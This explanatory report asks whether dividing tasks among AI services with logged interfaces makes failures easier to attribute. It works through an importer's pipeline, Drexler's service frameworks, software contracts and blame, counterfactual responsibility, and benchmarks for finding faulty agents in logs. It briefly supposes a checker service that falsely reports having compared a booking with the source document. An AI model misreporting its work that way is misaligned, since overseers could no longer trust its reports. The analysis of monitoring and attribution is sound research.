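# Do explicit interfaces between AI services make failures easier to attribute than a single model does?

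## The claim and what it assumes

Fault attribution means finding out which part of a system produced a wrong result. When an ordinary program fails, an engineer can usually narrow the search to a module by reading the logs. Attribution is harder in trained neural networks because nobody can read most of their internal computation the way an engineer reads code. One proposed remedy is to divide a task among several AI systems that send each other messages, and to keep those messages. Proponents argue that when something goes wrong, an investigator can then follow the messages back to the part that failed.

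In this report, a *service* is an AI system that performs a bounded task and returns a result to its caller, which may be a person or another service. An *interface* is the point where one service passes a message to another, along with the rules for that message. A *monolithic model* performs the whole task itself, with no recorded hand-over between separate parts. A *fault* is a defect in a part or in the design, and a *failure* is the wrong result that the user gets. *Attribution* means identifying the part, and if possible the step, whose fault produced the failure. The evidence for attribution is the *trace*, an ordered record of which part acted at each step of a run, on what input, and with what output.

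Suppose that an importer uses three services. An extractor reads the delivery date from a supplier's document, a scheduler books transport for that date, and a checker reviews the booking. The document gives 3 June, but the extractor returns 8 June. The scheduler books a lorry for 8 June, the checker approves because the booking agrees with the date it received, and the goods arrive five days late. The late delivery is the failure. The fault is whatever defect in the extractor turned a 3 into an 8. An investigator with a trace of what each service received and returned can work backwards from the failure. The checker approved two matching dates and the scheduler booked the date it received, so both outputs are consistent with their inputs. The extractor returned 8 June for a document that says 3 June, so the search stops at the extractor. If one model had read the document and booked the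 lorry itself, the investigator might have only the document and the wrong booking, with no record of the steps between them.

### Comprehensive AI services

The idea of building advanced AI this way owes most to Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each perform some kind of task, such as translation or engineering design, with some of them coordinating others. He was arguing against a picture, common in writing on AI risk, in which advanced AI arrives as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Because some services build new ones, the collection can add a capability it lacks, and in that sense it is as general as the single agent would have been. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing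 Superintelligence*, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

Drexler took the pattern from software engineering, where people define a system by the functions of its parts and the interfaces between them, without specifying how each part works inside. He expected high-level services to call narrower ones, which would call others in turn. An investigator who traces a failure to one service, such as transport, may therefore still have to search among the services it called.

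The report's ninth section comes closest to an argument about attribution, claiming that a transparent system can contain opaque parts. Drexler grants that deep learning produces opaque systems and that it would be unwise to count on being able to read them. But he argues that developers can control a system's inputs, and that information absent from those inputs, in both training and use, will also be absent from its outputs. For example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contains no language. The same limit applies to groups of systems, since a component cannot pass on information it does not have, whatever code it communicates in. Developers can also provide a capability through an external tool. If the tool is efficient, and the system is trained with access to it and under pressure to economise, the system will not develop its own version, so its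 use of the capability will be a visible call to a known resource.

People can then watch the calls between services. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would raise no concern by calling food-preparation services, but a call to a service that synthesises neurotoxins might trigger a warning, even if nobody understands how either service works inside. He suggests that such observations would help with ordinary debugging as well as safety.

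Most of this supports ruling services out. If the scheduler never received the supplier's document, it cannot have misread it, and the investigator can reject that hypothesis without examining the scheduler. That is very useful in a system with forty services, but it doesn't locate the fault. The run with the late lorry makes the same calls in the same order as a good run, so the pattern of calls would not reveal the problem. To find the extractor's error, somebody has to compare the content of its message with the document. Drexler claims only that developers can monitor the flows between components if they choose to, and an interface doesn't help a later investigation unless somebody logged it.

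### Stronger versions of the claim

In reporting Drexler's model, Shah made a stronger claim than Drexler had. He wrote that because services communicate through clearly defined channels, the system "is interpretable and transparent, even though each service may be opaque." Drexler had written only that people can have substantial high-level understanding of a system while understanding its internals poorly. Shah also doubted that such systems would last. Training one system end to end had worked better than more structured designs in vision and language, and apparently would soon do so in robotics. He therefore expected services to come first and a monolithic agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. If he is right, readable interfaces reduce performance, and developers will have a reason to give them up.

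Olivia Lee makes the attribution claim explicitly in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (2021), a paper for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Lee argues that one service's output does not flow automatically into the next, so people can verify each output separately. If errors do spread, Lee argues, they follow defined channels, and programmers can trace them to "one or a few subagents" instead of writing off an entire agent as badly trained. Lee supports this by analogy with decomposition in software engineering.

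The pause between services in Lee's account is a design choice, and many pipelines lack it. The importer's extractor, for example, hands its date straight to the scheduler. A system that stops for verification at every interface also loses much of the speed that made automation attractive. Lee also writes that errors in training one model will not propagate to the models that use its outputs. That is true of the models themselves, since the extractor's defect does not alter the scheduler, but the error still affects the results. The scheduler worked perfectly but booked the wrong day because the extractor gave it the wrong date.

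Drexler later adapted his proposal to large language models in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). In this version, generative models propose several plans, other models criticise and compare them, and task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in increments while further systems monitor the results. His small-scale example is travel planning, where the bounded task is making reservations. The model that produces a plan has to pass it on, because another component must act on it. Drexler infers that plans will necessarily be interpretable by those components, and "with caveats" by people. Evaluators can reject a poorly explained plan. He takes the same general position in the later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which proposes steering very strong capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents.

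A component may be able to execute a plan in which a person could not find the mistake. The scheduler can act on "8 June" as readily as on "3 June". The open agency model also changes who fills the roles. Drexler stresses that division of labour does not imply division of competence, and that one large model could play every part. This weakens the argument from missing information. If the extractor's message arrived empty, a scheduler with a general language model inside could use its general knowledge of delivery dates to supply a plausible one.

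A reader commenting on *The Open Agency Model* disputes Drexler's related inference that the goals of such a system will be easy to change. The commenter points out that corporations and ant colonies have many components, yet their goals can be notoriously hard to change, and concludes that concrete architectures have to be analysed in detail. The same caution applies to tracing faults, which is not necessarily easier in a system with several parts.

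### Repair and blame

People trace failures for at least two purposes, which can call for different answers. An engineer wants to know what to change to prevent the failure from happening again. A customer, an insurer or a court wants to know who should be held responsible. Drexler has repair in mind when he mentions debugging, and so does Lee, who adds that operators could shut down a faulty service and keep the rest. Drexler turns to blame in the open agency model, where he argues that accountability relationships are a reason not to merge planning, performance, reporting and auditing into a single opaque process.

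In the case of the late lorry, the part to repair may not belong to the party to blame. The easiest repair may be to give the checker access to the supplier's document, even though the checker did everything asked of it. Blame might fall on the company that sold the extractor, or on the importer who chose a checker that never sees the original. Assigning blame depends on what the parties owed each other and on a definition of responsibility. A log doesn't contain that definition, though formal theories try to provide one.

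Assigning blame also requires stronger proof than debugging does, because a wrong accusation costs somebody else money, while a wrong guess in debugging wastes only an afternoon. An engineer can test a guess by *replay*, which means re-running the system from a recorded point with one thing changed, such as replacing 8 June with 3 June to see whether the booking comes out right. When blame is at stake and the three services belong to three companies, each company has a reason to keep the log that suits it.

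### What has to be true

The backward search through the importer's trace is easy because the example assumes everything the search needs. Four conditions must hold for messages to show which part went wrong.

The trace has to be complete and truthful. In *Role Architectures*, a sequel to the open agency article, Drexler (2023) says that attempts to understand a composite system should concentrate on what it "reads, writes, or communicates", which is a fair description of a complete trace. Messages are only part of this. Suppose the extractor keeps notes on how each supplier writes dates, and a bad note from March causes the misreading in June. The June messages will not contain the cause. Drexler recognizes that persistent memory makes tasks less independent of one another, and he wants stored information in a form that people can audit, though he warns that this may be hard to achieve.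 Even a complete trace can contain false statements, for example if the checker writes "compared with source document" without having opened the document.

The messages must also have an agreed meaning. "Delivery date: 3 June" could be the day the goods reach the customer or the day the carrier collects them. If the extractor supplies the arrival date and the scheduler books collection for that day, two engineers reading a perfect log can still blame different services. Messages between services also need not be in words. In the discussion under Shah's summary, a commenter imagined a language model that serves several other services (text classifiers, a keyboard's auto-correction, a translator) and learns from the errors they send back. Shah answered that the shared representation would become more specialised to the services and less interpretable to humans. One could still record every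 number that crossed the interface. Drexler doubts that using human language is enough to keep messages readable.

An investigator must be able to judge each output against its input. Engineers try to make this possible with a *contract*, a checkable statement of what a component may assume about its input and must guarantee about its output. The extractor's contract is simple to check, since anyone can look at the document. The scheduler's is harder to check because whether it chose the right carrier depends on what the carriers were offering at that moment, and those offers may be gone by the time anyone investigates. Checking also gets harder as services become more capable. Lee allows each service to be superintelligent at its narrow task, and it is far from obvious how people would verify each of such a service's outputs.

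Lee's partial answer is to add services that predict and check outcomes. For example, a map service forecasts how long a route will take, and another service compares the forecast with the actual journey time. This works where the right answer eventually becomes known. Even then, engineers can tell from a mismatch that the model may need retraining, but not whether the map was wrong or the traffic had changed.

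Finally, the claim assumes that the fault lies in one service. Suppose the supplier's document gives the delivery date as "3 June, subject to confirmation". The extractor is specified to return a date, so it returns 3 June. The scheduler is specified to choose the cheapest booking, which is non-refundable. The checker compares the dates and approves. The supplier then moves the delivery to 10 June, and the importer pays for an empty lorry. Every output is right for its input, so the backward search never reaches a faulty service. This is an *interaction failure*, a failure that occurs even though each component met its own specification. An attribution rule may still identify a *decisive step*, the step treated as responsible, but here the choice would depend almost entirely on the rule rather than the trace.

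Drexler concedes that some configurations of stable, optimised components could show unexpected and problematic emergent behaviour, and later that coupled services might develop unintended and risky behaviour resembling that of an agent. He thinks this problem is more tractable than confining a self-modifying superintelligence, and he may well be right. His remedy is for developers to notice and avoid the architectures that produce such behaviour. That places the fault in the design, so someone looking for a faulty service would find none or blame the wrong one.

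### The comparison with a single model

All four conditions concern services, but the claim is comparative, so it also needs the premise that a monolithic model offers no equally good record. Drexler defends this premise by arguing that complex tasks have a structure, and that performing one in a black box reproduces the structure inside the box while hiding its organisation. But he was comparing services with a hypothetical agent that rewrites itself, and Lee's comparison was much the same. It is easy to be more transparent than such an agent. A present-day language model can run with fixed parameters, and it can write out reasoning before its answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. In *Role Architectures*, Drexler remarks that asking a system to break a task into roles strongly parallels chain-of-thought prompting.

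The parallel is imperfect in a way that favours services. In the importer's pipeline, the document's date can reach the scheduler only through the extractor's message. A single model that writes "delivery date: 8 June" still has access to the document and may act on something else. Lee, however, describes the monolithic alternative as several networks that pass outputs to one another while people interpret only the final output. On that description, both designs produce intermediate results, but nobody can read the monolith's. *Interpretability* research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation, aims to make them readable.

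Many systems in use fall between the two designs. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents based on language models as a predictive core joined to an engineered runtime, the surrounding software that handles tools and orchestration. According to the paper, this boundary makes modular tooling and governance possible but creates a bottleneck in integrating control across it. Messages can also be recorded at the boundary, so even an agent with only one model can leave a trace of its tool calls. The practical choice is therefore often between many interfaces and few.

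The usual scores for attribution methods do not work well for this comparison. *Agent-level accuracy* is the share of failed runs in which a method names the same component as a reference label, and *step-level accuracy* is the same share for steps. A monolithic model has only one component, so any method that names it gets 100 per cent agent-level accuracy without helping the engineer locate the fault. If the goal is repair, a fairer test would give both designs the same tasks and the investigators equal time, and count how often they find a change that removes the failure.

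## What theory says an interface can settle

The strongest theoretical argument for interfaces comes from contracts, because software can check a contract while the system runs and report which side broke it, without anyone having to inspect how either side works.

### Contracts and blame

Software engineers usually write a contract for a function, a piece of program that takes an input and returns a result. The contract's assumption about the input is the *precondition*, and its guarantee about the result is the *postcondition*. *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) gives the example of a function that accepts whole numbers above 9 and returns whole numbers from 0 to 99. If another part of the program calls this function with 5, the precondition fails and the caller is at fault. If the function receives 12 and returns 140, the postcondition fails and the function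 is at fault. The contract system tests the input at the call and the result at the return, and those two tests are enough to assign blame.

The importer could write a similar contract for the extractor. The precondition might be that the document contains a delivery date, and the guarantee might be that the extractor returns a date found in the document. Someone who sends the extractor a photograph of a lorry breaks the precondition. If the extractor returns 8 June for a document that gives only 3 June, it breaks the guarantee. A system that checks the guarantee at the hand-over would then stop before the scheduler booked anything.

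Programmers had used contracts of this kind for years, and the designers of the language Eiffel built a philosophy of software design on them. Findler and Felleisen extended them to functions that one module passes to another. This is harder because no test at hand-over can establish how a function will behave on every later input. Their system instead attaches the contract to the function and checks it at each call, which may come much later and in a different module. The system therefore has to record where the contract was made as well as where it was broken.

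Their practical example comes from DrScheme, a programming environment that other people can extend with plug-ins. A plug-in passes DrScheme a function that builds a panel for the preferences window, and DrScheme calls that function only when a user opens the window. Without a contract attached to the function, a defect in the plug-in would show up as an error in DrScheme's own code, long after the plug-in passed the function.

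Blame also becomes less obvious when a party receives a function, because that party then calls it. Suppose the importer gives the scheduler a price service to consult. The scheduler must send it valid routes, and the price service must return positive prices. The scheduler's contract is written (route → price) → booking. If the scheduler sends an invalid route, the scheduler is at fault. If the price service returns minus 40 euros, the importer is at fault for having supplied it. Findler and Felleisen's general rule is to count how many arrows a condition stands to the left of. If the number is even, including zero, the function itself is responsible, and if it is odd, the function's caller is. "Route" stands to the left of two arrows, "price" to the left of one and "booking" to the left of none, so the scheduler is responsible for routes and bookings and the importer for prices. In every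 case the party that supplied the bad value takes the blame. An AI service that receives a tool to call later is in the scheduler's position, and the same rule would cover it.

A contract usually covers only some aspects of correct behaviour. Findler and Felleisen's contract for a square-root function at first requires only that the result not be negative, which would let the function return 7 as the square root of 9. They then tighten it so that the square of the result must lie within 0.01 of the input. The extractor's contract has the same weakness as their first version. If the supplier's document also contains an invoice date of 1 June, the extractor can return that date without breaking its contract, because the date does appear in the document, and the lorry then comes on the wrong day.

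### Whether blame leads to the bug

If the importer also has a contract on the final booking, that contract may still catch the mistake, but the contract system will then blame the scheduler. The system blames a party whose contract failed, and the defect may be somewhere else. *Does Blame Shifting Work?* (Lazarek, King and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that researchers had claimed for years that blame helps programmers find bugs, and that nobody had tested the claim systematically. Earlier theory had established the weaker claim that a correct contract system blames a component that controlled the bad value at some point.

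Lazarek and colleagues' introductory example is a program that lists prime numbers. One part, *sift*, removes multiples of a number from a list. Another part, *sieve*, applies *sift* repeatedly, and a third, *primes*, publishes the list and guarantees that every number on it is prime. The researchers planted a defect in *sift*, so the list contained 4. The contract system blamed *primes*, which had only published the list that *sieve* supplied. A programmer who finds nothing wrong in *primes* can write a stricter contract for *sieve* and run the program again. The blame then moves to *sieve*, and after another round it moves to *sift*. The researchers call this process blame shifting.

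They tested it with simulated programmers on seven programs of 10 to 59 components, written in Racket, a language with an elaborate contract system. The researchers made many defective versions, each with one small change such as a plus sign in place of a minus. They wrote contracts for every component at three levels of strictness: no requirement at all, the type of value expected, and as full a description of correct behaviour as they could manage. An algorithm acting as the programmer ran the program, raised the contract of whichever component was blamed by one level, and repeated this until it could go no further. The largest program has about 10<sup>28</sup> combinations of contracts, so the researchers sampled the starting points.

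The researchers followed 43,745 of these trails through 228 defective programs. The blame ended on the defective component in all but 276 trails (about 0.6 per cent). This is strong evidence that, under the conditions of the experiment, blame can guide the search for a defect.

The 276 exceptions all came from one program, which draws floor maps for a game, and they made up about 7 per cent of that program's trails. They show what this kind of contract cannot settle. In a simplified version of the bug, two functions take numbers from a shared list that begins 1, 2, 3, 30, and pass them to a component that accepts only numbers up to 10. The first function should take two numbers and the second should take one, but a defect makes the first take three. The second then gets 30 and passes it on, and the contract blames it rather than the first function, which passed on only acceptable numbers.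 Racket's standard tools for building contracts could not limit how often a component may draw from the list, so no stricter contract built with them would move the blame. Two AI services that draw delivery slots from one calendar could fail in the same way. If one took too many slots, a contract on each message would blame the other, which found the calendar empty.

Lazarek and colleagues also made the search easier in ways that matter for AI services. Each program contained exactly one defect, in one component, and they acknowledge that many real faults may have no single location. They began with 1,411 altered programs and excluded some, including those in which even the strictest contracts detected nothing. They could write strict contracts because they knew what each component was supposed to do, which is harder to specify for a service like the scheduler.

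A contract can also be wrong. Racket's error messages name the component to blame, with the caveat "assuming the contract is correct". Contracts are ordinary code and sometimes share code with the components they test. Lazarek and colleagues warn that a defect in the shared code can make the system blame the wrong component or miss a violation. They avoided this by protecting shared code with its own strictest contract. Developers of AI services have no equally simple protection. If the importer uses the same language model to extract the date and to check it against the document, the model may misread the 3 both times. This is more likely if one large model plays every part, as Drexler suggests it could.

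In *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types*, Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the 2020 experiment had not compared blame with anything else, so its success could not be credited to blame alone. When a contract fails, the program also halts and prints a stack trace, a list of the function calls in progress. A programmer might find the bug just as quickly from that list, without looking at the blame.

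The new experiment concerned gradual typing, in which programmers declare the types of values (number, text, list) in some modules but not others. It compared three ways of handling a mismatch between a declaration and what the undeclared code does. Under the Natural method, the system checks every value that crosses between declared and undeclared code and blames exactly one boundary. Under Transient, it makes shallower checks and blames a list of modules, which for some programs omits the module at fault and includes others that are not. Under Erasure, which industrial languages such as TypeScript use, it discards the declarations before the program runs, so the programmer gets only the underlying language's ordinary error messages.

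The simulated programmer added type declarations to whichever module it suspected. If the declarations exposed the mismatch, the search ended. Otherwise, the programmer ran the program again. In one mode it followed the blame, in another it ignored the blame and used the stack trace, and in a third it chose modules at random. Random choice always works eventually, so the third mode measured how much effort the search takes by chance.

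Over roughly 72,000 scenarios, Natural was the most useful method, followed by Transient and then Erasure, as the theory predicts. But Natural was only marginally more useful than Transient, and neither was much better than Erasure. In most scenarios, provably correct blame helped the simulated programmer no more than imprecise blame did. Lazarek (2024) similarly concluded, in a dissertation on contracts and gradual typing, that carefully designed blame helps with debugging but that plain stack traces appear to do nearly as well.

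This suggests that, for repair, much of an interface's benefit comes from having separate parts and a record of which ones were active, and less from identifying exactly which part broke an agreement. But the finding may not carry over to AI services, because a stack trace exists only when something halts the program. Nothing halts the importer's pipeline, because the wrong date is still a valid date. Checking the date against the document might provide the only warning before the goods arrive late, so a contract could be more useful there than it was in Racket. The experiment also assumed that the type declarations were right and the code was wrong, so it provides little evidence about disputes over the contract itself.

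### Responsibility as a counterfactual

In other theories, which don't rely on contracts, the cause of a failure depends on what would have happened if some part had acted differently. Under the simplest version, which lawyers call the "but for" test, the extractor's error caused the late delivery if the goods would have arrived on time without it. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned this idea into a mathematical definition of causation, in which an investigator describes a situation with variables and equations for how each variable depends on the others. Two versions of the importer's pipeline show why they needed more than the "but for" test.

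In the checked pipeline, the importer has given the checker a copy of the supplier's document and told it to compare the dates. The extractor returns 8 June, the scheduler books that day, and the checker misses the discrepancy. The goods would have come on time if the extractor had been right, or if the checker had caught the error, because the importer would then have changed the booking.

In the unchecked pipeline, the extractor again returns 8 June, and the scheduler independently picks the wrong warehouse from the importer's address list. The delivery succeeds only if the lorry goes to the right warehouse on the right day, so correcting either error alone still leaves the importer without the goods.

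| Extractor | Other service | Checked pipeline (other service is the checker) | Unchecked pipeline (other service is the scheduler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | fails | fails |
| right | wrong | succeeds | fails |
| wrong | right | succeeds | fails |
| right | right | succeeds | succeeds |

The "but for" test correctly identifies both errors as causes of the failure in the checked pipeline. In the unchecked pipeline it identifies neither, which is absurd because the two errors fully explain the failure. Halpern and Pearl solve this by letting the investigator change something else first, within limits set by their definition, and then apply the test. If the investigator corrects the scheduler's address, the outcome depends on the extractor's date, so the extractor's error counts as a cause. The scheduler's error counts for the same reason.

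Hana Chockler and Halpern (2004) measured an event's responsibility for an outcome by how many other things must change before the outcome depends on that event. If the smallest number of changes is *k*, the event's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before any single vote for the winner became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1.

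In the checked pipeline, the outcome depends on the extractor and on the checker without any other change, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1 for each. In the unchecked pipeline, one other change is needed before the outcome depends on either the extractor or the scheduler, so *k* is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2.

Lloyd Shapley's value, from cooperative game theory, instead divides a total among the participants. To apply it here, we start from a run in which both services are right and switch them to their wrong outputs one at a time. We attribute the whole failure to the service whose switch causes it, then average over both orders. In the checked pipeline, if the extractor goes wrong first, the checker catches the error and the delivery still succeeds, so we attribute the failure to the checker when it goes wrong too. In the opposite order, we attribute it to the extractor. Each service's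 share is therefore 1/2. In the unchecked pipeline, whichever service goes wrong first causes the failure, so the average is again 1/2 each.

Shapley shares are the same in both pipelines, although the repairs differ. An engineer can fix the checked run by correcting either service, but has to correct both to fix the unchecked one. The degree of responsibility reflects this difference, because it is 1 when correcting that error alone would have been enough. But degrees do not have to add up to 1, and in the checked pipeline they add up to 2, so they cannot be used to divide costs. If the late delivery costs 1,000 euros, each party pays 500 euros under Shapley shares in either pipeline.

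The shares also depend on where the designers drew the interfaces. Suppose the company that sells the checker adds a second, independent check of the same date, and this one misses the error too. The failure now required three errors to coincide, so each service has a share of 1/3. The company's liability rises from half to 2/3, even though it took more care. Merging all the services into one would give that service the entire share. A measure that changes with the number of services can divide liability between parties that agreed on the design beforehand, but it is a poor guide to which design makes faults easier to find.

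All of these calculations use the whole table, but a trace contains only its top row, the run that took place. To fill in the other rows, somebody has to replay the system with a changed message or reason about what each service would have done. Interfaces help with this because an investigator who corrects the extractor's message can be sure that the scheduler receives the new date, whereas a single model has no such message to edit unless researchers can find its equivalent in the internal computation. But an engineer who corrects one message at a time in the unchecked pipeline will see the delivery fail each time, and may wrongly clear both services. Replay is also less conclusive when a service gives different answers to the same input, as language models often do. The checker might catch the error on a second attempt with nothing changed, in which case the table's entries become frequencies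 that take many replays to estimate.

### Rival definitions of the decisive step

To score attribution methods, researchers need one correct answer for each failed run. A degree of responsibility shared by two services does not provide one, so they add a rule that picks a single decisive step. Two benchmarks for systems of several language-model agents use rules that give different answers for the checked pipeline.

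Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake in a failed run a decisive error if correcting that one action, with everything before it unchanged, would make the run succeed. In their notation, the correction changes *Z* from 1 (failure) to 0 (success). If several errors pass this test, they choose the earliest. In the checked pipeline, the extractor's and the checker's errors both pass, but the extractor acted first, so its step is the decisive one.

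Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, introduce a benchmark, TraceElephant, that uses a different rule. It defines the decisive step as the first step after which every feasible continuation of the run ends in failure. They discuss a case very like the importer's, in which one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later should detect it but does not. They attribute the failure to the verifier, because the run could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error. By this rule, the checker's step is the decisive one in the checked pipeline.

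An attribution method that output "extractor" for this run would therefore be right by one standard and wrong by the other. More logging could not resolve the disagreement, since both rules use the same messages and the same judgments about what a correct answer from either service would have changed. Looking for the earliest error is the better way to find where the wrong date entered the system, while the rule of Chen and colleagues is more useful for deciding which safeguard to strengthen.

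Both rules also depend on easily overlooked details. When Zhang and colleagues correct a step, they assume that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". In the unchecked pipeline, the answer depends on what this phrase means. If it means that the scheduler runs again with the corrected date and still picks the wrong warehouse, then correcting either the extractor or the scheduler alone does not rescue the run, so the run has no decisive error. If it means that everything after the correction goes well, then correcting the extractor also removes the scheduler's mistake, so the extractor's step is decisive. On this second reading, the rule picks out the first mistake in the run and leaves the scheduler's error unreported, although the importer will lose the next delivery too unless someone fixes that error.

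Chen and colleagues' rule is hard to apply because it depends on which continuations count as "feasible". In the original pipeline, where the checker saw only the extracted date and the booking, nothing after the extractor's message could have recovered the right date, so the decisive step was the extractor's. If the checker also gets a copy of the document, the decisive step becomes the checker's, even though the extractor makes the same mistake. But other services could also recover the run. If 8 June fell on a Sunday, for example, a scheduler that uses a language model might flag the date as odd. That continuation is feasible in the ordinary sense, so under the equation alone the run would stay recoverable until the scheduler acted. Chen and colleagues avoid this result in their explanation of the rule, where an earlier mistake counts as recoverable if a later component "is explicitly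 responsible for checking and correcting it." Responsibility isn't part of their equation, so whoever applies it must first decide which component is responsible for catching the mistake.

### Duties

The same thing happens, less visibly, in the other approaches. The table of outcomes for the checked pipeline has no column for the scheduler. But if the scheduler had ignored the date it received and booked 3 June, the goods would have arrived on time, so on a bare "but for" test its booking caused the failure just as the extractor's misreading did. The table omits the scheduler because its job is to book the date it receives. Zhang and colleagues exclude it for the same reason. They consider only mistakes, and an action is a mistake only by some standard of what the service should have done.

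Duties matter more when no output is plainly false. In the example of the delivery due on "3 June, subject to confirmation", the scheduler could have prevented the loss by making a refundable booking, and the extractor might have prevented it by passing on the three words it left out. Whether either omission was an error depends on what the importer had asked for. The theories can't settle that, but they provide a way to calculate degrees and shares once somebody has decided it.

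A complete trace includes the instructions each service received, so it contains whatever duties people wrote down. If the checker was told to compare the booking with the supplier's document, the trace will show that it failed to do so. But if it was told only to "review the booking", the trace can show that it had the document, never opened it, and approved the date, without settling whether reviewing a booking includes reading the document behind it. The same messages are then consistent with two attributions. If reviewing includes reading the document, the checker broke its contract, and its step is the decisive one under Chen and colleagues' rule. If it doesn't, the checker did its job and the decisive step is the extractor's.

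In the doctoral thesis *Behavioral Software Contracts*, Findler (2002) treats contracts as a condition for a market in software components. Findler argues that producers and consumers must agree on each party's obligations and on standards for monitoring them and assigning blame. The importer should settle the meaning of "review" before a lorry is late, because afterwards, with 1,000 euros at stake, the company that sold the extractor and the company that sold the checker will each have a reason to interpret the word differently.

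## Experiments that search message logs for the fault

An investigator who has a complete log and knows what each service was supposed to do for the others still has to find the fault. The late lorry case produced only three messages, but a system of language-model agents can produce more than a hundred. In these systems, several models with different roles and tools send messages to one another. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether a language model can read the log of such a system and identify which agent and which step were at fault. Each agent corresponds to a service, so the scores roughly measure how much recorded messages help an investigator find a fault.

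### Who&When

The first benchmark for this task was Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2025. It contains the logs of 184 failed runs by 127 systems that were trying to answer questions from two public test sets, GAIA and AssistantBench. The questions involve work such as searching the web and combining information from several places. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and each produced one log of at most ten steps. The other 58 logs, which run from 5 to 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, one of which operates a web browser.

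Three experts divided the logs among themselves and labelled each with the agent and step responsible for the failure. The responsible step was the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The experts settled doubtful cases by discussion, then checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes a log, which is a good reason to automate it.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of finding the mistake in a log, mainly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the first, the model received the whole log at once and named the agent and step at fault. In the second, it read the log step by step and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, a binary search, it judged which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on that half until one step remained. The table gives the percentage of correct attributions when the model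 was also given the right answer to the original question.

| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Binary search | 44.1 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 6.9 |

The best average scores that Zhang and colleagues reported were 53.5 per cent for naming the agent, achieved by reading the whole log, and 14.2 per cent for naming the step, achieved by reading step by step. These averages cover both kinds of log, with and without the right answer. Random choice would score about 21 and 12 per cent on the same averages. Using the messages, GPT-4o therefore identified the agent that had failed much more often than chance, but the step only slightly more often.

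Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the log each method shows the model at once. The model needs the whole log to compare the agents' behaviour and pick out the one at fault. But models often struggle to find one detail in a long text, so reading the whole log works poorly for finding the faulty step. A model that reads step by step can concentrate on each message, but it has to judge that message before seeing its consequences.

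The researchers also combined the two methods on the Magentic-One logs. The model first read the whole log to name an agent, then checked only that agent's actions, step by step. Step accuracy rose from 7.9 to 12.3 per cent because the model no longer had to consider the other agents' steps. This is direct evidence that dividing a system into named parts can shorten the search. However, the combined method used about 149,000 tokens (the units in which models process text) per log, compared with 88,000 for reading step by step, and it still picked the wrong step in seven out of eight logs.

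Accuracy fell as the logs grew longer, and for logs of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero with all three methods. Engineers may not need the exact step, since they can read the messages around it. On the Magentic-One logs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the label 43 per cent of the time, so an engineer who read every step in that range, up to eleven in all, would still miss the fault more than half the time.

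The methods did better at finding patterns across many failures. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible, even though they were wrong about many individual runs. That could be enough for an engineer deciding which agent to improve first. But it is a weak test, because a method that always blamed the web-browsing agent would also have passed. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to agent-level accuracy in general, since a method can score well by always guessing the agent that fails most often.

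### How false alarms add up

Long logs are hard to search partly because false alarms accumulate as steps are added. Suppose a log has 50 steps, one of them faulty, and a model judges each step separately. It flags the faulty step 90 per cent of the time and any given sound step 5 per cent of the time. On average, it flags 49 × 0.05, or about 2.5, of the sound steps. If its errors are independent, the probability that it flags only the faulty step is 0.9 × 0.95<sup>49</sup>, or about 7 per cent.

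The next table applies the same error rates to logs of other lengths. The last column is for a model that stops at the first step it flags, as in Zhang and colleagues' step-by-step method, and for a fault that is equally likely to be at any step.

| Steps in the log | Sound steps flagged, on average | Faulty step is the only suspect | First flagged step is the faulty one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 81% | 86% |
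| 10 | 0.45 | 57% | 72% |
| 50 | 2.45 | 7% | 33% |
| 130 | 6.45 | 0.1% | 14% |

The importer's three-step pipeline is easy to search even if the model reading the log makes mistakes. If the importer divided the same work into 50 recorded steps, a successful search would locate the fault more precisely, but there would be many more sound steps that the model could flag by mistake. For the faulty step to be the only one flagged in 80 per cent of 50-step logs, the model would have to flag fewer than one sound step in 400. An ordinary program that checks whether the extractor's date appears in the supplier's document might be that accurate, but a language model judging whether the scheduler chose a sensible carrier probably would not be.

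Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that misunderstands the task may flag many sound steps in one log and none in the next. This doesn't change the average of 2.45 sound steps flagged per log, but the 7 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. In the most extreme case, the model would flag all 49 sound steps in 5 per cent of logs and none in the others, and the faulty step would be the only one flagged about 86 per cent of the time.

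Errors also spread to later steps in a log. Once the extractor has returned 8 June, the scheduler's booking and the checker's approval both contain the wrong date, and a model could reasonably flag either. Newer methods therefore try to distinguish the step where an error began from the steps that passed it on.

### Tracing the error backwards

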